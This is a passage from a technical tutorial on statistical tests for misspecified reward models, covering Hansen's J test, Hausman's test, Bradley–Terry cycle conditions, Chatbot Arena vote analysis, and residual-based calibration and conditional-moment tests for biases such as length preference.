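2. Count these quantities, q, and the unknown parameters, p. The test needs q to be greater than p.
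3. Estimate the covariance matrix S of the sampling errors in the q quantities. They are often correlated, for example when two restrictions use the same estimated choice probability.
4. Choose the parameters that minimise g′S⁻¹g, where g is the list of q quantities. Imprecise quantities then count for less.
5. The minimum is J. If the model is true and the sample is large, J follows a chi-squared distribution with q − p degrees of freedom.

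(If S refers to a single observation instead of the sample averages, the minimum must be multiplied by the sample size.)

The person with γ = 0.7 now chooses between the same two rewards at delays of zero, one and three steps, 1,000 times at each delay. The analyst again assumes γ = 0.9 but estimates both rewards. Three log odds and two unknowns leave one degree of freedom. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the observed shares equal the true probabilities.

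| Delay of the later reward | Share who wait | Best fit with γ = 0.9 | Gap in log odds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 72.0% | 0.055 | 0.071 |
| One step | 59.9% | 61.6% | −0.071 | 0.065 |
| Three steps | 42.2% | 41.6% | 0.026 | 0.064 |

Choices at different delays are independent, so J is the sum of the squared ratios of gap to standard error, about 2.0. This is below the 5% critical value of 3.84, so the test does not reject. But the estimated rewards are 3.8 and 4.7, so the later reward appears only 25% better than the immediate one when it is really twice as good. An assumption can therefore distort the reward badly without changing any prediction by more than two percentage points. With 1,000 choices per delay, the test has only about a 29% chance of detecting the error. With 10,000, the same shares would give a J of about 20, and the test would clearly reject.

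Estimating γ as well would solve this analyst's problem, because the three log odds give γ = 0.7 and rewards of 1 and 2. But it would also use up the last degree of freedom, so J would be zero in nearly every case. Suppose the person discounts hyperbolically, dividing a reward by one plus its delay. The exponential model still fits all three delays perfectly, with γ = 0.37 and rewards of 0.58 and 1.58. Adding a fourth delay makes the model testable again. At ten steps, the fitted model predicts that the person will wait 36% of the time, but the true figure is 31%.

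Leaving out valid restrictions can also make estimates less accurate. In simulations with a million decision paths, Liu and Lin found that ignoring the equations for the final dates raised the typical error in γ from 0.055 to 0.305.

A large J does not show which assumption failed. The assumed form of discounting or distribution of the noise could be wrong, or the reward could have changed between settings.

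### Hausman's test

Hausman's comparison of two estimates can test one assumption more directly. Suppose an analyst wants to know how much weight drivers put on comfort relative to speed, but doubts the assumption that γ = 0.9.

The first estimate uses all the drivers' choices and relies on the assumption. Maximum likelihood makes it as precise as possible if the model is right, and it gives a ratio of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.05. The second estimate uses only choices whose consequences all arrive at once, so the discount rate doesn't affect it. It gives a ratio of 0.68 with a standard error of 0.08, which is larger because this estimate uses less data.

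The test statistic is the squared difference between the estimates, divided by the variance that this difference would have if the assumption held:

H = (0.68 − 0.50)² / (0.08² − 0.05²) = 0.0324 / 0.0039 ≈ 8.3

For one quantity, the 5% critical value is again 3.84, so the test rejects, with a p-value of about 0.004. To compare several quantities at once, the analyst uses the vector of differences and the difference of the two covariance matrices, with one degree of freedom per quantity.

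The variances subtract because the first estimate is efficient. If its error were correlated with the difference between the estimates, the analyst could reduce the first estimate's variance by adding or subtracting a fraction of that difference. Because the estimate is efficient, its variance cannot be reduced this way, so the correlation must be zero. The variance of the second estimate is then the variance of the first plus the variance of the difference.

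This argument fails if the estimates come from separate groups of people, because their errors are then independent and the variances add. The statistic becomes 0.0324/0.0089 ≈ 3.6, just short of rejection. The argument also fails if the first estimate is not efficient, for instance because each driver contributed many related choices. The formula can then produce a negative variance. A safer method is to resample whole drivers many times, compute both estimates each time, and use the spread of their differences. Neural networks add a further difficulty because their training rarely yields an efficient estimate.

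The analyst compared a ratio because harmless changes would affect the weights. Suppose that demonstrations give weights of 1 for comfort and 2 for speed, while comparisons by the same people give 3 and 6. A test on the comfort weight would reject decisively, although the people may just have been more consistent when they compared outcomes than when they drove. The ratio of comfort to speed is 0.50 in both cases. For a language-model reward, the counterpart is the ratio of two margins, which removes the scale and any shift that depends only on the prompt. The margin in the denominator should be well away from zero, or the ratio will be too noisy to use. When potential shaping is possible, the auditor has to canonicalise both rewards before comparing them.

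A rejection does not show which estimate is wrong. The drivers may not discount at 0.9, which would bias the first estimate. Or they may care more about comfort on the short trips that dominate the second, in which case both estimates are right, but for different situations. The analyst can re-estimate the first ratio with γ free. If it moves to about 0.68, discounting is a plausible explanation. If it stays near 0.50, the analyst should look for another. A third source of data that shares neither weakness would be stronger evidence.

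## Testing whether one score can represent the comparisons

A Bradley–Terry reward model gives each response a single score. Comparisons among three responses to the same prompt can show that this assumption is wrong. If A scores 1 point above B and B scores 1 point above C, A must score 2 points above C, but votes between A and C may imply a different gap. Comparisons therefore provide overidentifying restrictions without a reference reward or a second kind of data.

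### The cycle condition

Let ℓ_AB be the log odds that labellers prefer A to B, so that ℓ_BA = −ℓ_AB. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves that a set of scores can reproduce all the log odds exactly when they sum to zero around every cycle of compared responses. For three responses, the condition is

ℓ_AB + ℓ_BC + ℓ_CA = 0

If scores exist, the left side is (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A), which cancels to zero. To prove the converse, we can give one reference response a score of zero and score every other response by summing the log odds along a chain of comparisons from it to the reference. Two chains could give a response different scores only if together they formed a cycle with a nonzero sum.

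The auditor doesn't have to canonicalise the scores first, because a shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every log odds. Rescaling the scores multiplies each cycle sum by a constant, so a sum of zero stays zero.

If the comparisons connect all the responses, the number of independent cycles is the number of compared pairs minus the number of responses, plus 1. Four responses with all six pairs compared give three cycles. Two responses give none, so a dataset with two responses per prompt cannot violate the cycle condition, however many prompts it has. It may still contradict a particular reward model, for instance if the residuals follow a feature such as length. The auditor also needs repeated votes on each pair, because a single vote reveals little about the log odds.

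### A fit that reverses a majority

Xing gives an example with three responses. The last column shows the shares that a Bradley–Terry model predicts when fitted to an equal number of votes on each pair.

| Pair | Log odds | Share preferring the first | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 0.4 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

Majorities of voters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, so no majority contradicts another. But the cycle sum is 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. An auditor who checked only for cycles in the majority preferences would miss the problem.

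The sampling error of the sum shows whether chance could produce it. The variance of an estimated log odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where n is the number of votes and p the share. If each pair has 100 votes, the variance is 0.042 for each of the first two pairs and 0.095 for the third. These add up to 0.178, which gives a standard error of 0.42 and z ≈ 4.7, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the model ranks B above A although 60% of voters prefer A. When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry fit matches each response's total wins. Out of 200 votes each, A wins about 120 and B wins about 128, because B's large win over C outweighs its loss to A.

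Xing built the example to show the effect of uneven attention. Suppose careful readers would score the responses 2, 1 and 0. Hurried labellers notice only part of each difference, and the part varies by pair. Multiplying the true gaps by 0.4 for A against B, 0.2 for A against C and 2.0 for B against C gives the log odds in the table. The true gap between A and C is the largest of the three, but it is hard to see (perhaps C contains a subtle factual error), so the vote is close. If labellers were equally inattentive on every pair, the log odds would all shrink by the same factor and the cycle sum would stay at zero.

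### Splitting the log odds in two

Jiang and co-authors introduced a decomposition in 2011 that separates the log odds into a part that some set of scores can represent and a cyclic part that none can. The first part comes from weighted least squares. One chooses scores s to minimise the sum over pairs of

w_ij (ℓ_ij − (s_i − s_j))²

where w_ij is the share of all votes that went to that pair. What the best scores leave over is the cyclic part.

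In Xing's example, the best scores for A, B and C are 1.07, 1.33 and 0. They account for log odds of −0.27 for A over B, 1.07 for A over C and 1.33 for B over C. The remainder is 0.67 each for A over B, B over C and C over A, which adds up to 2.0 around the cycle. No change to the scores could remove any of this cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to the total, and the cyclic part accounts for 31% of it here.

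With more responses, the cyclic part can have two components. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes them as the curl, which comes from inconsistent triangles, and the harmonic part, which appears only when some pairs have no comparisons. For example, if voters compare only A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, the comparisons form a cycle of four with no triangles, so the auditor cannot trace an inconsistency to any three responses. Votes on A against C would split the cycle into two triangles and help locate the inconsistency.

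As the data grow, a Bradley–Terry fit converges to the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. Xing proves that these scores are nearly the least-squares solution when all the log odds are small. At a log odds of 2.0, the difference is visible (0.98 and 1.11 against 1.07 and 1.33), though the order is the same.

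The result depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If A against B gets twice as many votes as each of the other two pairs, the Bradley–Terry fit puts A first, although nobody's preferences have changed. If the cycle condition held, changing the share of votes on each pair would affect only the precision of the scores. Refitting with different weights on the pairs is therefore an easy way to check whether the misspecification affects the ranking.

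The scores can still have a definite meaning when the Bradley–Terry model is false. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, define a language model's score directly from the choice probabilities, either as its average win rate or as a least-squares projection of the log odds. Their confidence intervals for that score are valid without assuming that a single score per model explains the votes, but the scores still leave out the cyclic part of the preferences.

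### Testing many cycles at once

Squaring the z of 4.7 gives 22.4, which is Hansen's J statistic for this example. The cycles in a larger dataset share pairs, so their sums are correlated and an auditor cannot simply test each one separately.

A likelihood-ratio test handles them together. It compares the Bradley–Terry fit with a model that gives every pair its own probability, which can match the observed shares perfectly. If q is the observed share on a pair, p the fitted share and n the number of votes, the statistic is the sum over pairs of

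2n [q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

If the Bradley–Terry model is true and every pair has many votes, this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per independent cycle. In Xing's example with 100 votes per pair, it is about 25, above the 5% critical value of 3.84.

In real data, some pairs have few votes, which can make the chi-squared approximation poor. Other statistics, such as the cyclic share of the squared log odds, have no standard table. A parametric bootstrap solves both problems by simulation. The auditor fits the Bradley–Terry model, uses its probabilities to generate the same number of new votes for each pair, and recalculates the statistic. Any cyclic part in the simulated votes is noise, because the fitted model has none. After a few thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a statistic at least as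 large as the real one.

This bootstrap draws each vote independently, so the p-value is too small if a few people cast most of the votes on a pair. Resampling people, each with all their votes, is safer, as it is for Hausman's test.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, ask how small a departure any test could detect. Their test uses a random walk over the items. From item i, the walk picks an opponent j and moves there with a probability proportional to j's chance of beating i. Let π_i be the share of time the walk spends at i in the long run, and p_ij the probability that j beats i. Under a Bradley–Terry model, every pair satisfies

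(π_i + π_j) p_ij = π_j

The test statistic estimates the sum of the squared violations of this equation. Squaring an estimated probability would overstate the true square, so Makur and Singh replace p_ij² with Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), where Z is the number of wins in k comparisons. This estimate requires at least two comparisons of each pair.

If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the walk's transition probabilities around a loop would have the same product in both directions. This is the cycle condition applied to the walk. In Xing's example, the product is 0.029 around the loop from A to B to C to A, and 0.212 in the other direction. The ratio is 7.4, or e², and the exponent is the cycle sum.

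When voters compare all pairs of n items k times each, the smallest average departure that a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Makur and Singh prove that their test achieves this rate and that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. With k fixed, quadrupling the number of items halves the detectable departure, because small departures on many pairs add up. The proof assumes that votes are independent and that win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. If voters compare only some of the pairs, it also assumes that those pairs form a well-connected graph of the items.

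The theory doesn't give a usable rejection threshold, so the threshold comes from simulating Bradley–Terry models or shuffling the data. One shuffle swaps which item came first in a comparison. The other replaces a loop of outcomes in the data with the same loop in reverse, which would be equally likely under the null hypothesis. Because the test treats "A shown first" and "B shown first" as separate comparisons, it can also reject the null hypothesis merely because voters favour whichever response they see first.

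A departure near the detection limit can still make two reasonable rankings disagree, one based on π and the other on average win rates. Makur and Singh construct cases in which a departure proportional to 1/√n does this. With a fixed number of comparisons per pair, the smallest detectable departure shrinks at the same rate. The rankings also disagree for Xing's three responses. The walk spends 42.7% of its time at A and 42.3% at B, so A ranks first by π, but B has the higher win rate.

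### Votes from Chatbot Arena

Xing applied two of these tests to an older public set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The items are whole models rather than single responses. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes, which gives 74 − 32 + 1 = 43 independent cycles.

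The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log odds. Across 2,000 bootstrap datasets, its share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of them, giving a p-value of 0.008. A likelihood-ratio test gave a similar result, with a statistic of 70.6 on 43 degrees of freedom and a bootstrap p-value of 0.007. Noise therefore explains more than half of the cyclic share, but probably not all of it.

The best single set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. This figure is the likelihood-ratio statistic, 70.6, divided by twice the number of votes, which gives 0.0024 nats, or 0.0034 bits. Noise alone would produce a statistic of about 43, and subtracting it leaves an estimated true loss of 0.0013 bits. For two evenly matched models, a loss of that size means the predicted win rate is off by about two percentage points. Whether that matters depends on the use, but the loss is much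 smaller than the 0.060 bits in Xing's three-response example, where the fit reverses a majority.

The rejection holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). It is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it disappears if sparsely compared pairs are also included. The excess was largest for coding prompts, at 8.1% against 4.5% from noise, and absent for mathematics prompts. Xing had expected hard-to-judge prompts to produce more cycles, but the coding result alone is only weak evidence (p = 0.088). The platform chose which models to pair, and these 74 pairs are only 15% of the 496 possible.

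### Where cycles can come from

The Arena votes pool many people and many prompts, and pooling can create a cyclic part even if every person has consistent preferences. Suppose a third of voters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses these shares as an example. Each log odds is log 2, so the cycle sum is 2.08, and the best-fitting single score predicts 50% for every pair.

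Pooling voters can break the condition even when they don't disagree about quality. Suppose half the voters are careful and follow a Bradley–Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0, while the other half guess. Averaging their choice probabilities gives log odds of 0.80 for A over B, 0.80 for B over C and 1.05 for A over C, so the cycle sum is 0.55 rather than zero. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes still ranks the responses correctly, but the misspecification distorts the margins. This may be harmless for best-of-n selection but can change a KL-regularised optimum.

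The assumed shape of the noise can also be at fault. If voters follow a single score but their errors have a normal distribution, scores of 2, 1 and 0 can produce choice probabilities of 84%, 84% and 98%, and the log odds sum to −0.42 around the cycle. Okahara and colleagues discuss a condition called strong stochastic transitivity, which helps to separate this case from more serious ones. It requires that if voters favour A over B and B over C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as each of the other two. Every model in which the difference between single scores determines the choice probabilities satisfies this condition, whatever the shape of the noise. The normal example and the one with the guessers both satisfy it. Xing's example doesn't, because 60% is less than 88%, so a single score couldn't represent those comparisons under any other noise shape.

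An auditor who has voter identities can run the test separately for groups of people or types of prompt. If the cycles disappear within groups, pooling is a good explanation for them, provided the smaller samples had enough power to detect cycles.

Votes alone cannot establish that inattention is the cause. Xing shows that any proposed reward can explain any set of choice probabilities if voters may have a different bias on each pair. Other measurements, such as response times, could help identify the cause. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, where the experimenter knows the true gap. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, while the choice carried 0.0001. If labellers also slow down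 on close comparisons, platforms that record response times could learn about difficulty in a way that collecting more votes would not allow. But judging angles is much simpler than judging essays, and a labeller who misses a hidden error may answer quickly.

How finely the auditor groups responses also affects the result. Suppose that, in the earlier three-way tie of opinion, a reward model's internal features cannot distinguish A from C. B beats C two thirds of the time but beats A only a third of the time, so it wins half its comparisons against the merged pair. The merged data contain no cycle, yet the model's predictions are exactly as bad as before. Dong and colleagues prove that the loss of any reward model splits into one term for distinctions its features discard and another for comparisons that no score can reconcile. Richer features reduce the first term but can expose more cycles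 and raise the second. In their experiments with joke ratings and sushi preferences, the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. An auditor should therefore test the original responses, because grouping them by a model's features can hide the conflict.

### Biases that behave like scores

The most serious limit of all these tests is that they cannot detect a bias that changes a response's score by the same amount in every comparison. Suppose that the intended scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and that labellers add 1.5 points to B because it uses a familiar format. Their choices then follow scores of 2, 2.5 and 0. The log odds are −0.5 for A over B, 2.5 for B over C and −2 for C over A. These sum to zero, so the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly, but it ranks B above A.

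Xing proves this for any bias that can be expressed by giving each response a single number and taking the difference between the two numbers in a pair, such as a bias toward concise answers. The cycle condition can detect a bias only if no set of scores can reproduce it.

### Models that add a cyclic part

Several models from 2026 keep the single score and add a term for cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use this formula for the log odds of preferring response i to response j:

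r_i − r_j + v_iᵀWv_j

Each response has an ordinary score r and a vector v. W is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the last term. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the term is proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. Placing A, B and C a third of a turn apart gives each an equal advantage over the next. With a suitable scale, that advantage is 0.67, and adding the least-squares scores of 1.07, 1.33 and 0 reproduces Xing's log odds exactly.

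An earlier design, the General Preference Model, uses only the vector term. If the vectors lie on a circle, a response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. The members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no response can beat them all. Huang and colleagues prove that extra dimensions help, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still some cycle for which no response can beat every member. The separate score removes this restriction. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, their combined model improved on both Bradley–Terry and the vector-only design, by 1.23% with one small language model.

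The score r in such a network matches the score part of the decomposition only if the vectors average to zero. Huang and colleagues assume this but don't enforce it, and giving every vector a length of 1 doesn't guarantee it. If the average isn't zero, the vector term also favours some responses over others, and an auditor who reads only r will miss that contribution.

Okahara and colleagues impose constraints that make the split unique. Their model has a score for each item, a cyclic part, and a term for measured features of each pair, which can explain some of the scores and some of the cyclic part. A prior distribution pulls the remaining cyclic part towards zero unless the data clearly support it. The output includes the probability that a consistent ranking exists, and a ranking in blocks when the data are insufficient to order every item. They applied the model to dominance contests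 between animals, which involve few individuals. A language model has far too many possible responses for every triangle to have its own parameter.

Adding a free cyclic part removes the restrictions that made the Bradley–Terry model testable. Three responses form one cycle, so a model with a score for each response and one cyclic number can match any three pairwise log odds. The auditor then has to test the model's predictions on pairs it was not trained on. If the data have only two responses per prompt, they contain no cycles, and any cyclic structure the network learns comes from how it generalises across prompts.

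Another approach keeps the Bradley–Terry model and discards data that conflict with it. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, rank language models using another model as the judge. They reword each prompt several times, count the cycles in the judgments for each version, and drop the versions with too many cycles before fitting the scores. This may remove prompts on which the judge was erratic. But if the cycles reflect a real conflict between two standards of quality, the filter removes the evidence, and a cycle test on the remaining judgments will be too favourable to a single score. An auditor should run the test before filtering and check what the discarded prompts have in common.

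## Reading the residuals of a fitted reward model

Many preference datasets have only two responses to each prompt and one vote on each pair, which rules out a cycle test. An auditor can still compare each vote with the probability that the reward model gave it and look for patterns in the errors. This can even expose a bias that behaves like a score, such as a bonus for familiar formats, as long as the voters don't share it.

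### What a residual contains

Let m be the margin of the first response over the second, and let y be 1 if the labeller chose the first and 0 otherwise. The residual is

e = y − σ(m)

At a margin of 2, the model predicts that labellers will choose the first response 88% of the time. The residual is 0.12 when they do and −0.88 when they don't. If the predictions are right, residuals average to zero in any large group of pairs, provided the auditor chose the group without looking at the votes.

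A shift that depends only on the prompt cancels out of the margin, so it doesn't affect the residuals. Rescaling the scores does change the residuals, even though the model still ranks every pair the same way. For example, doubling every score turns a margin of 1 into 2 and a prediction of 73% into 88%.

Residuals on the training data reveal little. In the common design with a linear last layer, let h be the internal state from which that layer computes the score. Training to the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss makes

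Σ e · (h₁ − h₂) = 0

over the training pairs. If h encodes length linearly, the training residuals are uncorrelated with differences in length, however badly the model handles length on new pairs. Multiplying the equation by the layer's weights gives Σ e · m = 0, so the scale looks right as well. Early stopping makes both results approximate, but an overfitted model can still look well calibrated on its training pairs and have margins that are far too large on fresh ones. The auditor therefore needs held-out pairs.

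### Separating scale from length

Suppose that on 1,000 held-out pairs the model gives the longer response an average probability of 0.70 of being chosen, but people choose it 620 times instead of the expected 700. The standard deviation of that count is about 14.5, so z ≈ −5.5. (If the predictions vary from pair to pair, the standard deviation is a little smaller and z is further from zero.) Chance is a very poor explanation for the gap, but the gap alone doesn't show that the model overrates length.

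But the same shortfall can arise in a model that treats length correctly and merely exaggerates all its margins. If longer answers to these prompts tend to be better, the model will usually favour them, and exaggerated margins will make its average prediction for them too high. To tell the two errors apart, the auditor treats the scale as a free parameter and fits

P(choose 1) = σ(a · margin + b · feature difference)

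Here the feature difference is 1 if the first response is longer and −1 if it is shorter. A value of *a* other than 1 is a difference in scale. A nonzero *b* is an error that rescaling cannot remove.

The next table shows two ways in which people could choose the longer response 620 times.

| Model's favourite | Pairs | Predicted share for the longer response | Actual share if only the scale is wrong | Actual share if only length is wrong |
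|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response | 800 | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Shorter response | 200 | 30% | 39% | 22% |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 70% | 62% | 62% |

The two explanations differ on the 200 pairs in which the model favours the shorter response. Shrinking exaggerated margins moves a prediction of 30% up towards 50%, while removing a bonus for length moves it down. For the first set of votes, the regression gives a = 0.53 (standard error 0.07) and b = 0.00 (standard error 0.09). For the second, it gives a = 1.01 (standard error 0.09) and b = −0.44 (standard error 0.11).

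In the first case, the difference is harmless for best-of-n selection, and the developer can correct for it in KL-regularised training by dividing β by 0.53. In the second case, the model over-rewards longer responses by about 0.44 points relative to shorter ones, which is misspecification. When a differs from 1 and b differs from 0, the excess is −b/a in the model's own units.

If the model had predicted exactly 70% for the longer response in every pair, the margin would have been proportional to the feature difference, and no regression could have separated a from b. Similarly, swapping a pronoun in *WinoGender*, a test of gender bias, always changes the length by the same amount, so *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) could not estimate a separate effect of length on that test.

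According to *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025), if every item has its own free score, the data cannot identify the effect of a fixed property of the items, because the scores can absorb it. The auditor's regression avoids this problem by keeping the reward model's scores fixed up to scale. Even with free scores, the data can identify the effect of a property of the comparison itself, such as which response the labeller saw first, just as they can identify home advantage in sport. Adding a constant to the regression measures this effect if the first response in each pair is the one the labeller saw first. Leaderboards can also adjust for length, because they rank whole language models, whose responses differ in length from prompt to prompt. For example, Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark used in *Quality Determines Direction, Length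 Shapes Magnitude* (2026), includes a length term in its Bradley–Terry model.

### What the held-out labels must be like

The regression assumes that the held-out labels are correct. If the people who supplied them share the model's bias, b is zero and the regression doesn't reveal the error. A random slice of the training dataset therefore tests only whether the model learned its annotators' choices.

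Those choices may not be what the developer wants. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied seven preference datasets with a regression much like the auditor's, but used the difference in word count instead of the margin. Users of LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) were 31 percentage points less likely to choose a response if it refused the request. Often they were voting for toxic content. A reward model that learned this preference perfectly would have no pattern in its residuals on other LMArena votes. To detect the problem, an auditor needs labels from people who follow the intended standard and who have time to check the answers to factual questions.

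The scale a also depends on the labellers. If the held-out votes come from people who are more careful than the training annotators, a will exceed 1 even though the reward model learned its training labels correctly. A single scale may not fit all labellers. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) gives each group of annotators its own temperature, which divides the margin before the model predicts a choice. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fits a temperature for each user together with weights on several rewards. It requires the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights and a higher temperature could cancel. An auditor can estimate a separately by topic or by group of labellers. With a single a, exaggerated margins on one topic can produce a spurious b if the model mostly favours long responses there.

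Careless votes can do the same. Suppose the model is right about quality, but one vote in five is a coin toss. When the model gives the longer response a 98% chance, people choose it 88.4% of the time, and when it gives a 40% chance, they choose it 42% of the time. Fitting the regression to these two cases gives a = 0.55 and b = −0.10, although the model makes no error about length. Random votes shrink large margins by a greater proportion than small ones, so no single multiplier can reproduce their effect. The auditor can let the predicted log odds be a curved function of the margin and check whether b is still nonzero.

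A single b may also be too simple. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), a response one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time on an average prompt, but 66% when one of the study's prompt scores was one standard deviation higher. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length had the strongest association with people's ratings, and that the association was stronger for long prompts and controversial topics. A reward model with the right average preference for length could still overrate length on simple questions and underrate it on hard ones. Multiplying the length difference by a measure of the prompt and adding the product to the regression would test for this.

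If the Bradley–Terry assumption is false, the sign of a fitted effect can also differ from the sign of the preference in the labels. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an example with four responses, two of which show a given behaviour. The log odds of people's choices favour that behaviour on average, yet the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are lower on average for the two responses that show it.

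### Looking for patterns beyond a chosen feature

Statisticians and econometricians have devised more general tests of the same idea. In the tests below, the auditor lists the option the model scores higher first in every pair, so that all margins are positive and all predictions are at least 50%. Before testing, the auditor also rescales the margins by the fitted a, because otherwise a test may reject only because of scale.

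**Grouped calibration.** A model is calibrated if events to which it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. David Hosmer and Stanley Lemeshow's test, from 1980, sorts the predictions into perhaps ten groups of similar size. The null hypothesis is that the favourite's share of wins in each group matches the average prediction. With n pairs in a group and an average prediction of p, the statistic is the sum over groups of

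(observed wins − np)² / (np(1 − p))

On held-out data, the test statistic roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per group, minus one overall if the auditor estimated the scale on the same pairs. The result can depend on where the group boundaries fall.

The test cannot detect errors that cancel within a group. Suppose that in each of 2,000 pairs, a model predicts a 70% chance that people will choose the response it scores higher. That response is the longer one in half the pairs, where people choose it 62% of the time, and the shorter one in the other half, where they choose it 78% of the time. The model overrates length, but these pairs add nothing to the statistic because the overall share is exactly 70%.

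Thies, Bengs and colleagues show in *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) that the problem also arises with rankings of several items, where a model's probability for a particular order can be right on average but wrong for every subgroup. They also prove that calibration on pairs does not guarantee calibration on complete rankings. Among the reward models they tested, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy, so an auditor cannot infer one from the other.

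**RESET.** James Ramsey published his Regression Equation Specification Error Test in 1969 for ordinary linear regression. It adds powers of the model's own prediction to the equation and checks whether they improve the fit. For comparisons, the enlarged model is

P(choose the favourite) = σ(a · m + c₂m² + c₃m³)

The null hypothesis is that c₂ and c₃ are both zero. A suitable statistic is twice the gain in log likelihood from adding the two terms, which follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples.

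RESET is good at detecting the curve that guessing produces. If one vote in five is a coin toss, the log odds are 0.78 at a true margin of 1 but only 2.05 at a margin of 4, where a straight line would give 3.1. RESET cannot detect an error unrelated to the size of the margin. In the example with 2,000 pairs, the prediction of 70% is right on average at that margin, so adding powers of the margin does not improve the fit.

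**Conditional moment tests.** Whitney Newey gave a general theory of these tests in 1985. The auditor chooses a weight w for each pair, which may depend on anything except the vote. The null hypothesis is that the average of w · e is zero, as it must be if the predictions are right. For predictions p that the auditor has not adjusted on the same data, the statistic is

z = Σ w · e / √(Σ w² · p(1 − p))

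Setting w to 1 if the favourite is longer and −1 if it is shorter gives z = −160/20.5 ≈ −7.8 for the 2,000 pairs. An auditor who also estimated the scale on these pairs must first regress w on the margin, weighting each pair by p(1 − p), and subtract the predicted values from w. The test is then nearly equivalent to testing whether b is zero.

The auditor can test for different errors by changing the weights on the residuals. For example, a weight of 1 for medical prompts and 0 elsewhere tests whether the model is too confident about medicine. The auditor can also test several weights at once with a chi-squared statistic. The test cannot detect any error that averages to zero under the chosen weights, so it depends heavily on the auditor's guesses about what might be wrong.

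**Bierens's test.** Herman Bierens removed much of that dependence in papers from 1982 and 1990. Let x be a list of features of the pair, such as the margin, the length difference and the number of tables. The null hypothesis is now that the residual averages zero at every value of x. Bierens proved that if this is false and the features are bounded, weighting the residuals by exp(t · x) gives a nonzero average for almost every choice of the vector t.

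One version of the statistic adds up the squared weighted averages over many values of t. It has no standard table of critical values, so the auditor needs a parametric bootstrap, as in the cycle tests. With unlimited data, the test will detect any average error that depends on x. It can miss errors that depend on something outside x, and with limited data it can also miss errors that change sign often as x varies. Adding features to x reduces the first problem but makes the second worse.

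**Kernel tests.** Adding up over all values of t is equivalent to comparing the pairs with one another. Krikamol Muandet and co-authors developed this form in 2020. The null hypothesis is the same as Bierens's, and the statistic is the average over all i ≠ j of

eᵢ · eⱼ · k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The kernel k is large when two comparisons are similar. If the model is wrong about some type of comparison, similar comparisons tend to have residuals of the same sign, and the average is positive. Because x can be a network's internal representation of the two responses, the auditor doesn't have to name any features. But the kernel determines what counts as similar, so if it treats a polite correction and a polite agreement as similar, errors in opposite directions on the two will cancel.

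An auditor can train a second model to predict the residuals instead of choosing a kernel, then use its predictions on held-out pairs as the weights w. The null hypothesis is again that nothing about a comparison predicts its residual, and the statistic is the same z. A large positive z means that the second model found a real pattern, but a z near zero doesn't rule one out, because the model may have failed to learn it.

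The auditor then has to identify the pattern, and Movva and colleagues' method can supply interpretable features for this. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each pair of responses with a few active features out of 32, and ask a language model to name the features. These account for only 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting votes. An auditor who adds the 32 features to the regression one at a time should expect one or two false alarms at the 5% level, and can guard against them by requiring a p-value below 0.0016.

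**Multiaccuracy.** Computer scientists who study fairness arrived at nearly the same condition. A predictor is multiaccurate for a collection C of weight functions if

|average of c(x) · e| ≤ α for every c in C

In the version that Michael Kim, Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou published in 2019, a learning algorithm searches for a function that violates the condition, then the procedure corrects the predictions and searches again. The audit step is therefore a machine-learned conditional moment test with a tolerance. Its null hypothesis is that no weighted error exceeds α, so the test doesn't reject a model for a trivial error just because the sample is huge. The test statistic is the largest weighted error the search finds, measured on fresh pairs.

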